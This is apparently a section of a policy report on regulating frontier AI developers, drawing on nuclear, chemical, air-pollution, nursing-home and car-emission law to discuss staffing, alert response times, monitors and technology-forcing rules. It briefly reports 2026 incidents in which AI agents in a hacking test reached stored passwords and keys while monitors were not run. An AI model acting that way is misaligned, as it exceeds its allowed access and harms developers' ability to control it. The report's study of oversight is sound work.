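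The note argues that the 1852 act undoubtedly made steamboats safer and that what it lacked was central enforcement. Its account of the *Sultana* supports the point about enforcement. Its evidence that the act improved safety is thin, because the book it cites for accidents after 1852 was printed in 1846.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulation has gone furthest in specifying how many staff must be present. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to power companies in 1980 that a licensed senior operator had to be in the control room at all times except when the reactor was in cold shutdown. Companies therefore needed at least two senior operators on site, so that the shift supervisor could still walk around the plant. The NRC made its staffing policy a binding rule in July 1983. For a single running reactor, the rule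 requires at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift, all individually licensed. A separate federal rule requires a systematic training programme for other named groups, including maintenance workers and instrument technicians.

Such a rule is precise enough to catch a lapse of a few minutes. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995), both reactor operators at the Shearon Harris plant left the control room on 28 November 1994 while the reactor was at power. One senior operator remained with three unlicensed trainees. When one trainee realised that nobody licensed was directly supervising him, the senior operator paged a reactor operator to come back. The plant had been below the legal minimum staffing for about four minutes.

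The NRC has recently moved away from fixed staffing numbers for new kinds of reactor. Under rules it completed in 2026, a company proposes a staffing plan suited to its design and its operators' workload. Once the NRC approves the plan, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to maintain that staffing until the plant has closed and removed its fuel. Requirements are lighter for reactors whose core safety functions do not depend on people, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Operators at those plants can work under a general licence.

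This approach is a better model for AI than the 1983 numbers because an approved plan could allow for changes in staffing needs. The first section's example company, for instance, needed fewer reviewers once its monitor raised fewer false alarms. Such a plan only partly resembles a frontier developer's safety framework, because a developer in California can rewrite its own framework, while a reactor operator works from a plan that the regulator has reviewed. The NRC also expects the plan to describe how operators will get engineering help in situations their procedures and training do not cover. OpenAI's on-call staff faced such a situation in June 2026, when an alert led them to a message board whose importance they did not understand.

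### Chemical plants

In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety management standard for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The standard requires a company to inspect and test its equipment and show that it follows accepted good engineering practice. It also requires written operating procedures, training for each operator before the work begins, and refresher training at least every three years. When a company changes a process, it must review the safety consequences first and tell the affected workers.

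Most of this is management-based. The company analyses its own hazards and writes its own procedures, and OSHA sets no minimum number of operators. But the procedures must state the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators, so that they carry it out safely and in time. OpenAI voluntarily adopted a similar arrangement after the July 2026 incident. An AI rule could use OSHA's approach almost unchanged by letting the company decide what its danger signs are but requiring it to write them down and name who acts on them.

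The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 explicitly gives OSHA the power to write such a rule. It defines a safety standard as one that requires conditions or the use of "practices, means, methods, operations, or processes". In 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to produce a chemical safety standard that had to include operating procedures, maintenance and employee training.

| Law | Equipment or result | People and methods | Where the power over people comes from |
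|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 112 | Numerical limit, or equipment where a limit is not feasible | Operator training, work practices, maintenance | Express, but work practices mainly replace a limit |
| Clean Air Act, section 129 | Numerical limits and monitoring | Training for everyone who controls emissions | Express, on top of the limits |
| EU Industrial Emissions Directive | Limits based on best available techniques | Operation, maintenance, management system | The definition of "techniques" |
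| Steamboat Act of 1852 | Boiler materials, pressure tests, safety valves | Licensed pilots and engineers | Congress wrote the rules itself |
| US nuclear rules | Approved reactor design | Licensed operators, minimum shifts, training | Express for licences and training, general safety power for shift numbers |
| US chemical process safety | Equipment built to accepted engineering practice | Procedures, training, shutdown duties | Congress listed the contents |

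### When practice rules may replace a number

Courts have enforced the restriction in section 112(h) strictly. The leading case is *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to EPA's national air rules. EPA had set standards for the kilns that make bricks and ceramics. For several kinds of ceramics kiln, it set no numerical limit and told operators to burn clean fuels, saying it had no data from which to calculate a limit.

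The court rejected this. A work practice may replace a limit only if measuring the emissions is technologically or economically impracticable, and EPA had shown only that it lacked measurements. The judges added that the kilns already burned clean fuels, so the rule would not have reduced emissions. They also struck down the standards for brick kilns, partly because EPA had considered only pollution-control equipment, although other factors, such as the type of clay, also affected emissions. That part of the ruling supports rules that cover more than technology.

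The Sierra Club had won, but the replacement rule took years. According to a later D.C. Circuit opinion, the group had to sue again in 2012 to force EPA to act, and EPA did not propose a new rule until December 2014. A badly justified practice rule can protect the public less than a modest limit would.

EPA did better with industrial boilers, where conditions change so much during startup and shutdown that the usual emissions tests do not work. It therefore set emissions limits for normal running and work practices for startup and shutdown. Operators had to start with clean fuels, switch on particulate controls within an hour of moving to dirtier fuel, and engage other controls "as expeditiously as possible". They also had to write a plan and record data such as temperature and pressure. The D.C. Circuit upheld these rules in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), calling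 work practices "a statutory Plan B".

The Sierra Club argued that "as expeditiously as possible" was as empty as a rule the court had rejected in 2008, which told plants to operate consistently with good pollution-control practice. The court disagreed because the new wording applied to particular devices, came with firm requirements, and produced records that outsiders could use to check an operator's excuses. It acknowledged that the rules were "less than exacting". EPA had very little data on industrial boilers, so it used data from power-plant boilers to estimate how long they took to reach stable operation. The judges accepted the estimate partly because the rule would generate better data for the next revision.

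An AI regulator with a law like section 112(h) would have a reasonable case for a staffing rule on monitoring, because it is hard to count the dangerous actions that a monitor misses. The regulator would have to argue that measurement is impracticable, not merely that nobody has collected the figures. A company that preferred a numerical target could reply that testers can plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor stops. If a court accepted planted tests as a workable measure, the agency would have to replace the staffing rule with a minimum percentage of dangerous actions that monitors must stop. Section 129 avoids this argument because it requires both numerical limits and trained people.

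### How clear the authority must be

Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect every agency that relies on broad wording. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which bases limits for power plants and other sources on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 EPA had decided that the best system for coal plants included generating less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. The Court ruled against EPA 6–3, saying that a decision of such economic and political importance needed clear authorisation from Congress, which the vague word "system" did not provide.

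The ruling does not limit agencies to considering equipment. The Court left open whether "system" covers only measures at individual plants, and training and maintenance would qualify even if it does. The U.S. Code also defines a standard of performance, the kind of limit at issue in the case, to include operating and maintenance requirements. The greater danger for AI rules is that if an agency tried to regulate frontier developers under an old consumer protection or trade statute, companies would argue that Congress had never clearly given it power over so large an industry.

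*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Congress can still leave choices to an agency, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate", and judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits. Section 112(h) uses such wording when it refers to the judgment of EPA's Administrator, but a court still struck down the ceramics rule in 2007 because the statute also defined "not feasible".

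### Nursing homes

The clearest warning for staffing rules comes from health care. By law, a US nursing home that takes federal money must provide enough nursing to meet its residents' needs and have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day, seven days a week. In April 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two largest federal health programmes, announced a stricter rule. According to the National Law Review's *District Court Strikes Down New CMS Rule Imposing Minimum Staffing Requirements*, it required a registered nurse on site around the clock and at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. For a home with 100 residents, that is 348 hours a day, or about 44 eight-hour shifts.

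Republican-led states and industry groups sued, calling the rule an existential threat to nursing homes, as Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reported. On 7 April 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the staffing requirements. KFF's *Texas Judge Overturns Controversial Nursing Facility Staffing Rule* (2025) quotes the judge as finding that CMS could not "eliminate consideration of a facility's nursing 'needs'" when it set minimum staffing. Congress had tied staffing to the needs of each home's residents, and CMS had replaced that with one national formula. CMS had also raised the hours a nurse must be on site from the eight Congress set to 24.

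A federal court in Iowa also struck down the rule, and Congress barred its enforcement until October 2034, according to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. CMS did not appeal the Texas decision, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS scraps 24-hour RN rule for nursing facilities*. In December 2025 the agency repealed the requirements, effective 2 February 2026, but the eight-hour rule remains.

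CMS dropped the numerical requirements in its 2024 rule but kept the management-based part, which makes each nursing home assess its own residents and the resources it needs to care for them. The same could easily happen to an AI rule, because a duty to plan is easier to fit within broad statutory wording and costs the industry less than a numerical requirement.

General wording in a statute can sometimes support a rule about staff. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the same agency use its general power to protect patients' health and safety to require COVID-19 vaccination for staff at hospitals and nursing homes that take federal money. The NRC's minimum shift staffing rules also rest on general safety powers and have been in force since the 1980s. In neither case had Congress already set a different requirement on the same subject, as it had for nursing home staffing.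 The Texas and Iowa rulings also come from trial courts, and no appeals court has reviewed their reasoning. Still, an agency that relies on general wording takes a legal risk that more specific wording would remove.

Congress suspended the nursing-home staffing rule for nine years, and better drafting would not have prevented this. The main complaint was cost, because homes would have had to hire many more nurses in a tight labour market. Frontier developers are far richer and would need to hire far fewer people, so a staffing rule for them should be easier to defend politically.

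### Drafting the power for AI

A legislature that wanted an AI standard covering both technology and practice could take most of the wording from these laws. It should let the regulator require safety technology together with the number, training, authority and working methods of the people who run it. Using the word "together" would follow section 129 and avoid the feasibility dispute that section 112(h) invites. If the statute itself set a number, such as one qualified person on call at all hours, it should say that the number is a minimum the regulator may raise, a provision missing from Congress's eight-hour rule for nurses.

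The equivalence clause in section 112(h) is also worth copying. It would let a developer use fully automatic shutdown in place of a person if the developer proved that the result was at least as safe. The statute should expressly cover tests and internal use, because many of the 2026 incidents began there.

In 1982 Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue training requirements for nuclear plant staff, either as regulations or as other guidance. The NRC published a policy statement that encouraged companies to run good training programmes but did not bind them. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 the D.C. Circuit held that the policy statement was not enough because Congress had ordered requirements. The NRC issued a binding training rule in 1993.

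## How does a regulator decide what is best available?

When a law lets a regulator require the best available technology and practice, the regulator still has to determine what is best. In the United States, the EPA calculates an answer from measurements at the cleanest plants. In the European Union, officials, companies and campaign groups exchange data and negotiate an answer. Both procedures work best with data from many similar plants, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they publish little.

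### Calculating a floor in the United States

EPA uses almost the same procedure for toxic air pollutants and for incinerators. It groups similar plants, collects data on their emissions, works out a floor (the least strict limit the law allows), and then considers whether to set a stricter limit.

The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title gives the formula for the floor. For new plants, the limit must be at least as strict as what the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice. For existing plants, it must at least match the average of the best-performing 12% of plants for which EPA has data, or of the best five if the group has fewer than 30. If EPA has data for all 200 plants in a group, the average of the best 24 sets the floor. EPA (2012) explained in a memorandum on new power plants that it considers cost only when deciding whether to set a limit stricter than the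 floor.

How a regulator groups facilities determines which ones have a limit. Congress told EPA to create a separate category for research facilities where fairness required one. In a 1995 audit, *Development of Maximum Achievable Control Technology Standards*, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that no such category existed. Of the nine standards EPA had finished, five exempted research facilities and four did not mention them. An EPA official told the auditors that some of these facilities made large quantities of goods for sale as test products. An AI regulator would have to decide early whether its group included models that a developer tests or uses only internally.

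EPA gets most of its data by asking for it. For its power-plant standards, EPA (2011) surveyed owners and operators nationwide. But when EPA regulated oil refineries, it sent the first questionnaire only to large companies, because they had the most advanced controls and would set the floor. Small companies complained that nobody had consulted them, and EPA had to send a second questionnaire.

*National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2013) shows how the calculation works in practice for sewage sludge incinerators. EPA counted 204 incinerators of two designs. Facing a court deadline, it looked for incinerators with the pollution controls it expected to perform best, surveyed nine municipalities and added records from state agencies, which gave it data on 25 incinerators. For one design, the best 12% would have been seven incinerators,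 but EPA had data on five. It argued on statistical grounds that the sample was large enough.

EPA then had to allow for variation. Emissions differ from one test to the next, so a limit equal to the best plants' average would put those same plants in breach about half the time. EPA therefore raises the limit to a level that the next test should stay below with 99% confidence:

limit = average + t × √(s² × (1/n + 1/m))

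Here s² is the variance of the measurements, n is the number of measurements, and m is the number that inspectors average in each compliance test, usually three. The multiplier t grows quickly as the number of measurements falls. Parker and Shrager (2014), in *Approach for Applying the Upper Prediction Limit to Limited Datasets*, put it at 2.90 for nine measurements, 3.75 for five, 6.96 for three and 31.82 for two. The two EPA officials ruled out using the formula with fewer than three measurements and called for extra checks with fewer than seven. One group they examined, existing furnaces that make ferromanganese, had only two members, and both set the floor. The limit for one class of pollutants was about twice their average emissions. The officials considered this reasonable because larger groups gave similar results.

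The allowance can also produce absurd results. For two pollutants, the floor for new sludge incinerators of one design came out looser than the floor for existing ones, so EPA applied the existing-plant floor to the new ones too.

The last step was to decide whether to set limits stricter than the floor. For one design, EPA had proposed a stricter mercury limit that would have required operators to inject activated carbon. It dropped the proposal after estimating that it would cost $80,000 to $100,000 per pound of mercury removed. The D.C. Circuit later sent parts of the rule back because EPA had not shown that some of its estimates were reasonable, but left the limits in force in the meantime.

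### Negotiating a reference document in Europe

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive covers about 52,000 installations. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020), a bureau in Seville convenes a working group for each industry, with experts from national governments, companies and environmental organisations. The group first agrees which kinds of pollution matter most in that industry. It then collects performance data from plants and plots each plant's emissions alongside the techniques it uses. The experts use this data, rather than a floor calculated by officials, to agree which techniques count as best and what range of emissions plants achieve with them.

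The result is a long reference document whose key chapter, the conclusions, becomes law. A forum of governments, industry and campaign groups gives a public opinion on the draft, and the Commission adopts the conclusions after a committee vote. For large combustion plants, the forum gave its opinion in October 2016 and the Commission adopted the binding text, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/1442* (2017), the following July. National authorities then have four years to update each plant's permit to match. Each document was expected to cost €5 million to €10 million in administration.

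The EU system gives experts more room for judgement than the American one. They can ignore a plant with good figures and poor techniques, or ask why two plants with the same equipment perform differently. National authorities can also grant a weaker limit where a plant's location or technical features would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit.

The evaluation found two weaknesses that an AI regulator should avoid copying. First, authorities usually set permit limits at the least strict end of the agreed range, although these were still mostly stricter than the old permits. Second, as the directive stood in 2020, only the emission ranges were fully binding, while authorities had to use descriptions of good practice, such as those on monitoring and environmental management, as a reference. An AI law that worked this way would have weaker rules on staffing and procedures than on technology.

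### Eight developers and one alert

Suppose a regulator wants to limit how long a frontier developer may take to get a human decision on a serious alert. Eight developers report average times of 5, 10, 15, 20, 60, 120, 240 and 480 minutes. Because the group has fewer than 30 members, the American formula sets the limit for existing developers at the average of the best five, which is (5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 60) ÷ 5 = 22 minutes. Four developers would have to speed up, including the one that takes 60 minutes, even though its time is part of that average. New developers would have to match the best time, 5 minutes.

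Small changes in method move the limit a long way.

| How the regulator uses the figures | Limit in minutes | Developers already meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Single best developer | 5 | 1 |
| Median of the best five | 15 | 3 |
| Upper end of a European-style range | 20 | 4 |
| Mean of the best five | 22 | 4 |
| Mean of the best five, leaving out the fastest developer | 45 | 4 |
| Mean of the best five plus EPA's allowance for variation | 82 | 5 |

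The median is a realistic alternative, because EPA has interpreted "average" in the statute to allow it. The European figure assumes experts find that the four fastest developers all have someone on call who is authorized to stop a run, while the fifth has to phone a manager. The experts would then set a range of 5 to 20 minutes.

The 82-minute limit comes from putting the five averages into EPA's formula and testing compliance on three alerts at a time: 22 + 3.75 × √(482.5 × (1/5 + 1/3)). A real calculation would differ because EPA would normally have several measurements from each plant. But with so few developers, the allowance would probably still be large. Here it makes the limit looser than the slowest time among the best five.

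The 45-minute figure depends heavily on one company. Without the fastest developer, the one that takes 120 minutes would be counted and the floor would double. This could happen if the fastest developer closed, or if lawmakers copied another part of the statute, in which Congress excluded plants that had only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate. That exclusion applies to groups of 30 or more and keeps pioneers from immediately setting the limit for everyone else. Most AI practices worth copying are recent. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted many of theirs in the summer of 2026, so a similar exclusion would remove the companies a regulator wanted to learn from.

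The regulator would also have to define "new". In pollution law, a plant is new if construction starts after EPA proposes the rule. If the AI equivalent of a plant were a company, the 5-minute limit would apply to very few companies. If it were a model, the limit would soon cover most models in use, because developers replace them often.

#### Secret data

Developers have good reasons to keep their alert records confidential, since the records show what their agents did wrong and which behaviour the monitors catch. EPA faced similar worries when it wrote a rule for makers of bakers' yeast, an industry of 13 plants and about six owners. Two states helped with the work, and one company feared that its confidential information would reach a competitor based in one of them.

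With eight developers, even the published limit reveals information about individual companies. A limit of 5 minutes for new developers is exactly the best company's time. A developer that knows it is among the best five can use its own time to work out the average of the other four. Rounding the limit could reduce the problem, but the regulator would still need legal power to demand the records, because developers with poor results would be the least likely to volunteer them.

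#### No agreed measure

The eight figures may not measure the same thing. One developer may start timing when the software raises the alert, and another when someone's phone rings. The developer with the 5-minute average may count only its ten worst alerts of the year, while a slower one counts hundreds.

The measure may also be wrong. Suppose the developer that takes 480 minutes automatically pauses any agent that triggers a serious alert, and a reviewer looks at the case the next morning. The paused agents can do no harm overnight, yet the developer ranks last. If the regulator measured the time from the alert until the agent could no longer act, this developer might rank first.

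A fast decision can also be a bad one. If judged only on response time, OpenAI's on-call staff might have scored well in June 2026, when they saw no need to stop a hacking test.

Some practices can't be averaged because a developer either does them or doesn't. If only two of the eight developers rehearse emergency shutdowns, the median practice among the best five is not to rehearse them. The 1995 auditors found the same flaw in the pollution formula, where averaging the top 12% could produce a standard that required no control.

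#### A level set by those it binds

Every developer in the best five knows that its figure will help set its own limit. If the 60-minute developer reported 120 minutes instead, the floor would rise from 22 to 34 minutes. In an industry of 200 plants, where 24 set the floor, the same exaggeration by one plant would raise it by only 2.5 minutes. A developer could also keep the floor higher without lying, by waiting until the survey was over to hire the extra on-call staff it had planned.

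A regulator should set AI limits by examining the fastest developers' methods, as European experts do, and choosing a limit those methods can meet, rather than by averaging. It should explain the choice in public. Frontier developers can afford a strict limit. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes five or six staff. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost at most $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue above which California counts a frontier developer as large.

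The safety benefit of cutting response times from 22 minutes to 5 is less certain. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the stored passwords and keys roughly two and a half hours after the first alert, so a 22-minute response would have protected those credentials as well as a 5-minute one. Cutting the slowest developers' times from four or eight hours to 22 minutes is clearly worth the money. To justify a 5-minute limit, a regulator would need evidence that agents can do serious damage faster than they did that day.

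### Who should write the details

A regulator also has to decide which details belong in law. Schuett and colleagues ask two sets of questions about each safety practice. The first is about how specific a requirement can be, which depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what reduces it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how far companies' interests match the public's. The second is about whether lawmakers, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should fill in the details. That depends on who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating, and whether anyone can oversee the body that writes it. They apply these questions to nine practices that the UK government listed in 2023.

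| Practice | How specific | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safety measures to dangerous capabilities | Abstract | Developers, under close supervision |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | Developers |
| Reporting information to government and others | Specific | Regulators |
| Security, including model weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
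| Letting outsiders report flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI ones | Regulators, with standards bodies and companies |
| Marking AI-generated content | Fairly specific | Standards bodies |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Government for the topics, researchers for the methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | Standards bodies for goals, developers for methods |
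| Checking training data | Abstract | Developers |

Schuett and colleagues wanted to keep testing requirements abstract because they considered the science of testing immature, and because developers know best how to draw out their own models' abilities. Reporting requirements can be specific because governments already know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. These positions are approximate, and Schuett and colleagues say they are substantially uncertain about them.

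Their questions suggest dividing the work in the alert example. A statute could require that someone with authority to stop a run is always reachable and tell the regulator to set a time limit. A regulation could set the limit and say when it starts and ends. A standards body could define a serious alert and describe how to rehearse the response. If the eight developers ran that body, however, they could define "serious" so narrowly that the limit rarely applied. Schuett and colleagues warn about standards bodies that industry dominates. As one safeguard, they suggest that the regulator keep the power to decide whether following a standard counts as obeying the law.

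Since 2024, California has adopted a framework duty close to the broad start that Schuett and colleagues recommended, and the 2026 incidents have sped up the move to specific rules that they expected to come next. The two areas where specific rules now have the most support, sealing test environments and monitoring a developer's own agents, were not among the nine practices.

The assumption that developers are best placed to invent safety practices still looks right, because OpenAI and Anthropic designed most of the new procedures themselves. OpenAI's failure to run its existing reasoning monitors on its hacking tests also supports the assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public's. Developers may know best how to build a monitor without being the best judges of when to use it. Regulators therefore have a reason to leave the design of monitors to developers while specifying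 where they must run.

### Cost, lock-in and enforcement

The oldest objection to best-available rules is that they waste money and hold back new technology. Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart, two American law professors, argued in 1985 that a uniform standard sets the same requirement for every plant even though cutting pollution costs far more at some than at others. They also argued that it gives a plant little reason to improve once it has installed the approved equipment. They preferred pollution permits that companies could buy and sell.

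Suppose two plants must each cut ten tonnes of pollution, and it costs one of them $100 a tonne and the other $900. Together they pay $10,000. If the first plant could cut all 20 tonnes at $100 a tonne and sell its surplus cuts to the second, the total would be $2,000 for the same air quality.

This argument is much weaker for AI. A tonne of a widely spread pollutant does the same harm whichever plant emits it, but one developer's fast response to an alert does not stop an out-of-control agent at another. A safety limit therefore has to apply to every developer whose agents could cause serious harm. Cost still matters for small companies. The refinery rule split its industry because large urban refineries had already upgraded under earlier rules, while small rural ones had not and could least afford to. EPA estimated that the rule would force as many as seven companies to close, and the small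 refiners said that estimate was too low. An AI rule can avoid most of this problem by covering only large frontier developers.

Howard Latin, also writing in 1985, argued for uniform standards on the grounds that regulators rarely have the information needed to tailor rules finely, and that a uniform rule is easier to write, enforce and defend in court. Wagner made a similar argument in 2000.

The record of toxic air pollution rules supports technology-based standards. Before 1990, EPA had to base limits on health risk. It often could not say what level was safe, and for substances that cause cancer, its own method implied that only zero was. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, counted standards for only seven substances in two decades. They doubted that the technology-based system Congress introduced in 1990 would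 do better. By March 1995, EPA had issued nine standards covering 20 categories of plant, well behind the 45 categories due by November 1994 but far faster than before. The comparison does not settle the argument with Ackerman and Stewart, because they proposed tradable permits, not health-based limits.

Before 2010, EU law told authorities to base permits on the best available techniques but let them depart from the reference documents, and many permits were too lax as a result. The EU then made the documents' conclusions binding. The European Commission estimates that the damage from regulated sites' air pollution more than halved in about a decade, to just under €100 billion in 2017. Most of the fall came from large combustion plants, and a separate analysis found that emission limits were the main cause there. Those limits were mainly fixed numbers in an older directive, so the fall is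 better evidence for uniform limits than for the negotiated documents.

Lock-in is the more serious objection for AI, where methods change within months. Regulators can partly address it. European conclusions describe their techniques as "neither prescriptive nor exhaustive", and a plant may use any other method that protects the environment at least as well. The EU also allows plants to test emerging techniques for up to nine months under relaxed limits. But these provisions help only if somebody notices the better method. The Commission found that its working groups were not very good at spotting emerging techniques, and in 2017 it set up a pilot observatory to look for them. It has also tried to bring in more equipment suppliers, who benefit when the standard rises. An AI regulator could include companies that sell monitoring software, alongside the developers that have to buy it.

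A best-available rule can also discourage improvement in a way that an equivalence clause does not fix. A developer that cuts its response time from 20 minutes to 2 may face a 2-minute limit at the next review. A regulator could promise not to hold a developer to its own new record for a fixed period, while still using that record as evidence of what others can achieve. This would give pioneers some protection and, unlike the American exclusion, would not discard their data.

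Much of the risk of lock-in comes from what a rule measures. If a rule limited how long it takes to stop an agent from acting, developers could switch to automatic shutdown once that became safer, and an inspector could check compliance in the developers' own logs.

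## Can a rule demand safety technology that does not yet exist?

Congress and US regulators have ordered industries several times to do things that nobody could yet do, and courts have allowed it. Best-available rules cannot require this because they are based on what some companies already achieve.

A technology-forcing rule usually combines a target beyond current practice with a deadline, a penalty for missing it, and a waiver for companies that tried and failed. The waiver has to be hard to get, or companies will plan on getting it instead of meeting the target.

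Waiting until the technology exists can let companies delay a rule. In the 1960s California required pollution controls on cars only after a minimum number of developers had shown that they had devices that worked at a reasonable cost, so a carmaker could help delay the requirement by keeping quiet about its own device.

### Car emissions

Federal law in the 1960s also limited car emissions to what existing technology could achieve, and progress was slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay emission controls, and the carmakers settled.

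At the end of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars, starting with the 1975 model year, emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the 1970 limits allowed. EPA set the new limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Cars had to stay within these limits for 50,000 miles, or EPA could not certify the model for sale.

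Congress also allowed EPA to suspend the standard once, for one year. A company had to have tried in good faith to meet it and had to show that effective "technology, processes, operating methods, or other alternatives" were not available. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest, and the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the matter, must not have found that such means existed.

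Five companies applied for a suspension in spring 1972, and EPA had 60 days to decide. It gathered results from about 500 test vehicles, including some from catalyst makers and from carmakers that had not applied. Only one car met the standard, and no car had been driven 50,000 miles. EPA still refused the suspension because it predicted that the carmakers could comply in time.

The prediction rested on a simple formula:

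emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, EPA used a hydrocarbon factor of 0.80, which implied that their emissions would fall with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles by EPA's factor, well within the limit, and 0.75 by the Academy's, almost twice the limit. General Motors had not tested any car with the type of converter EPA thought best, so EPA took the untreated exhaust of a General Motors engine and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would clean it equally well.

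The carmakers sued, and the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The judges agreed that EPA could count on improvements made before production began, so "available" technology did not have to be ready when a company applied. But the only test results favoured the companies, and the Academy had concluded that the technology was not available. EPA therefore had to show that its prediction was reliable, and the judges thought it had not done so.

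The judges also compared the harm from wrongly granting a delay with the harm from wrongly refusing one. Delaying the standard for a year would do little damage, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. Refusing a necessary delay could in theory shut down an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. The judges did not believe EPA would ever allow a shutdown. They expected it to relax the standard at the last minute, which would hurt whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and a late relaxation would leave Ford selling cars that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'.

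In April 1973 EPA granted the one-year suspension but set interim limits, with stricter ones in California. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars from the 1975 model year, the year Congress had originally set for the full 90% cuts. After further postponements, those cuts took effect in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, five and six years late. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970 and attributes much of the improvement to the converter.

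The converter also needed a change in operating practice. Lead in petrol ruins the catalyst, so EPA required unleaded fuel for cars with converters, starting in 1974 according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*. The court had also been concerned about maintenance, because the test cars had received careful servicing and the judges doubted that ordinary drivers would pay for the same just to keep their emissions down.

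Gerard and Lave (2007) argue in *Experiments in technology forcing* that how a regulator carries out a forcing rule strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. They compare the emissions standard with a 1969 plan to require airbags. The regulator wanted automatic crash protection for front-seat passengers by July 1973, but airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. One difference was that Congress had written the emissions cuts into law, so EPA could postpone them by only a year, while the Department of Transportation had set the airbag deadline itself and could change it.

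### Vinyl chloride

Factories make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas that causes a rare liver cancer. The industry learned in confidence that the gas caused cancer in rats and did not tell the government's workplace health institute for six months, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1975). On 5 April 1974 OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air, down from 200. Four days later a laboratory reported cancers in mice at 50 ppm.

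OSHA then proposed that workers be exposed to no detectable amount of vinyl chloride. An industry statement quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* said that any limit below 50 ppm would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". OSHA settled on 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, one-fiftieth of that level. A federal appeals court upheld the limit and confirmed that OSHA could require improved or new technology, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA*. The judges gave companies three more months to comply, until April 1975.

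The industry survived, and PVC plants reduced exposure to vinyl chloride with local exhaust systems, modified equipment and automatic air monitors that found leaks quickly. None of this required a scientific breakthrough, so vinyl chloride is a milder case of technology forcing than the catalytic converter.

Some companies were already closer to the target than their public position implied. Notes of a *Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting* (1974) record that Hooker Chemical would support a limit of 25 to 30 ppm, although its plant was normally below 10 ppm. They also record that levels there had occasionally exceeded 50 ppm, which gave the company a reason to want a higher limit. But a regulator who knew only the company's proposal would have greatly underestimated how low the plant could keep its levels.

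### What courts mean by feasible

The fullest test of feasibility comes from *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), in which the D.C. Circuit reviewed OSHA's limit on lead in workplace air. To prove technological feasibility, OSHA must show that the means of meeting a standard are already in use, or that they have been conceived and industry can reasonably be expected to refine and spread them before the deadline. A typical company must have a reasonable chance of using engineering and work practices to meet the limit in most of its operations. To prove economic feasibility, OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of the cost and show that it is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, though some companies may fail.

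Lead smelters had to meet a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre immediately, 100 within three years and 50 within ten. OSHA had little evidence that they could reach 50. It relied on an expert who said that enclosing and ventilating the machinery, combined with rigorous housekeeping, could make almost any lead operation safe, and on a cleaner smelting process that existed only in a laboratory. The court accepted this evidence mainly because the companies had ten years to comply and could use respirators where the new controls fell short. OSHA estimated that reaching 100 micrograms would cost about half a cent per pound of lead, and that the smelters could raise their price by up to a cent.

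OSHA (1981) reported that the court had returned the standard for several other industries because the evidence of feasibility was inadequate. Six of those industries were still contesting OSHA's new findings when the D.C. Circuit (1991) ruled on the findings, more than a decade after the first decision.

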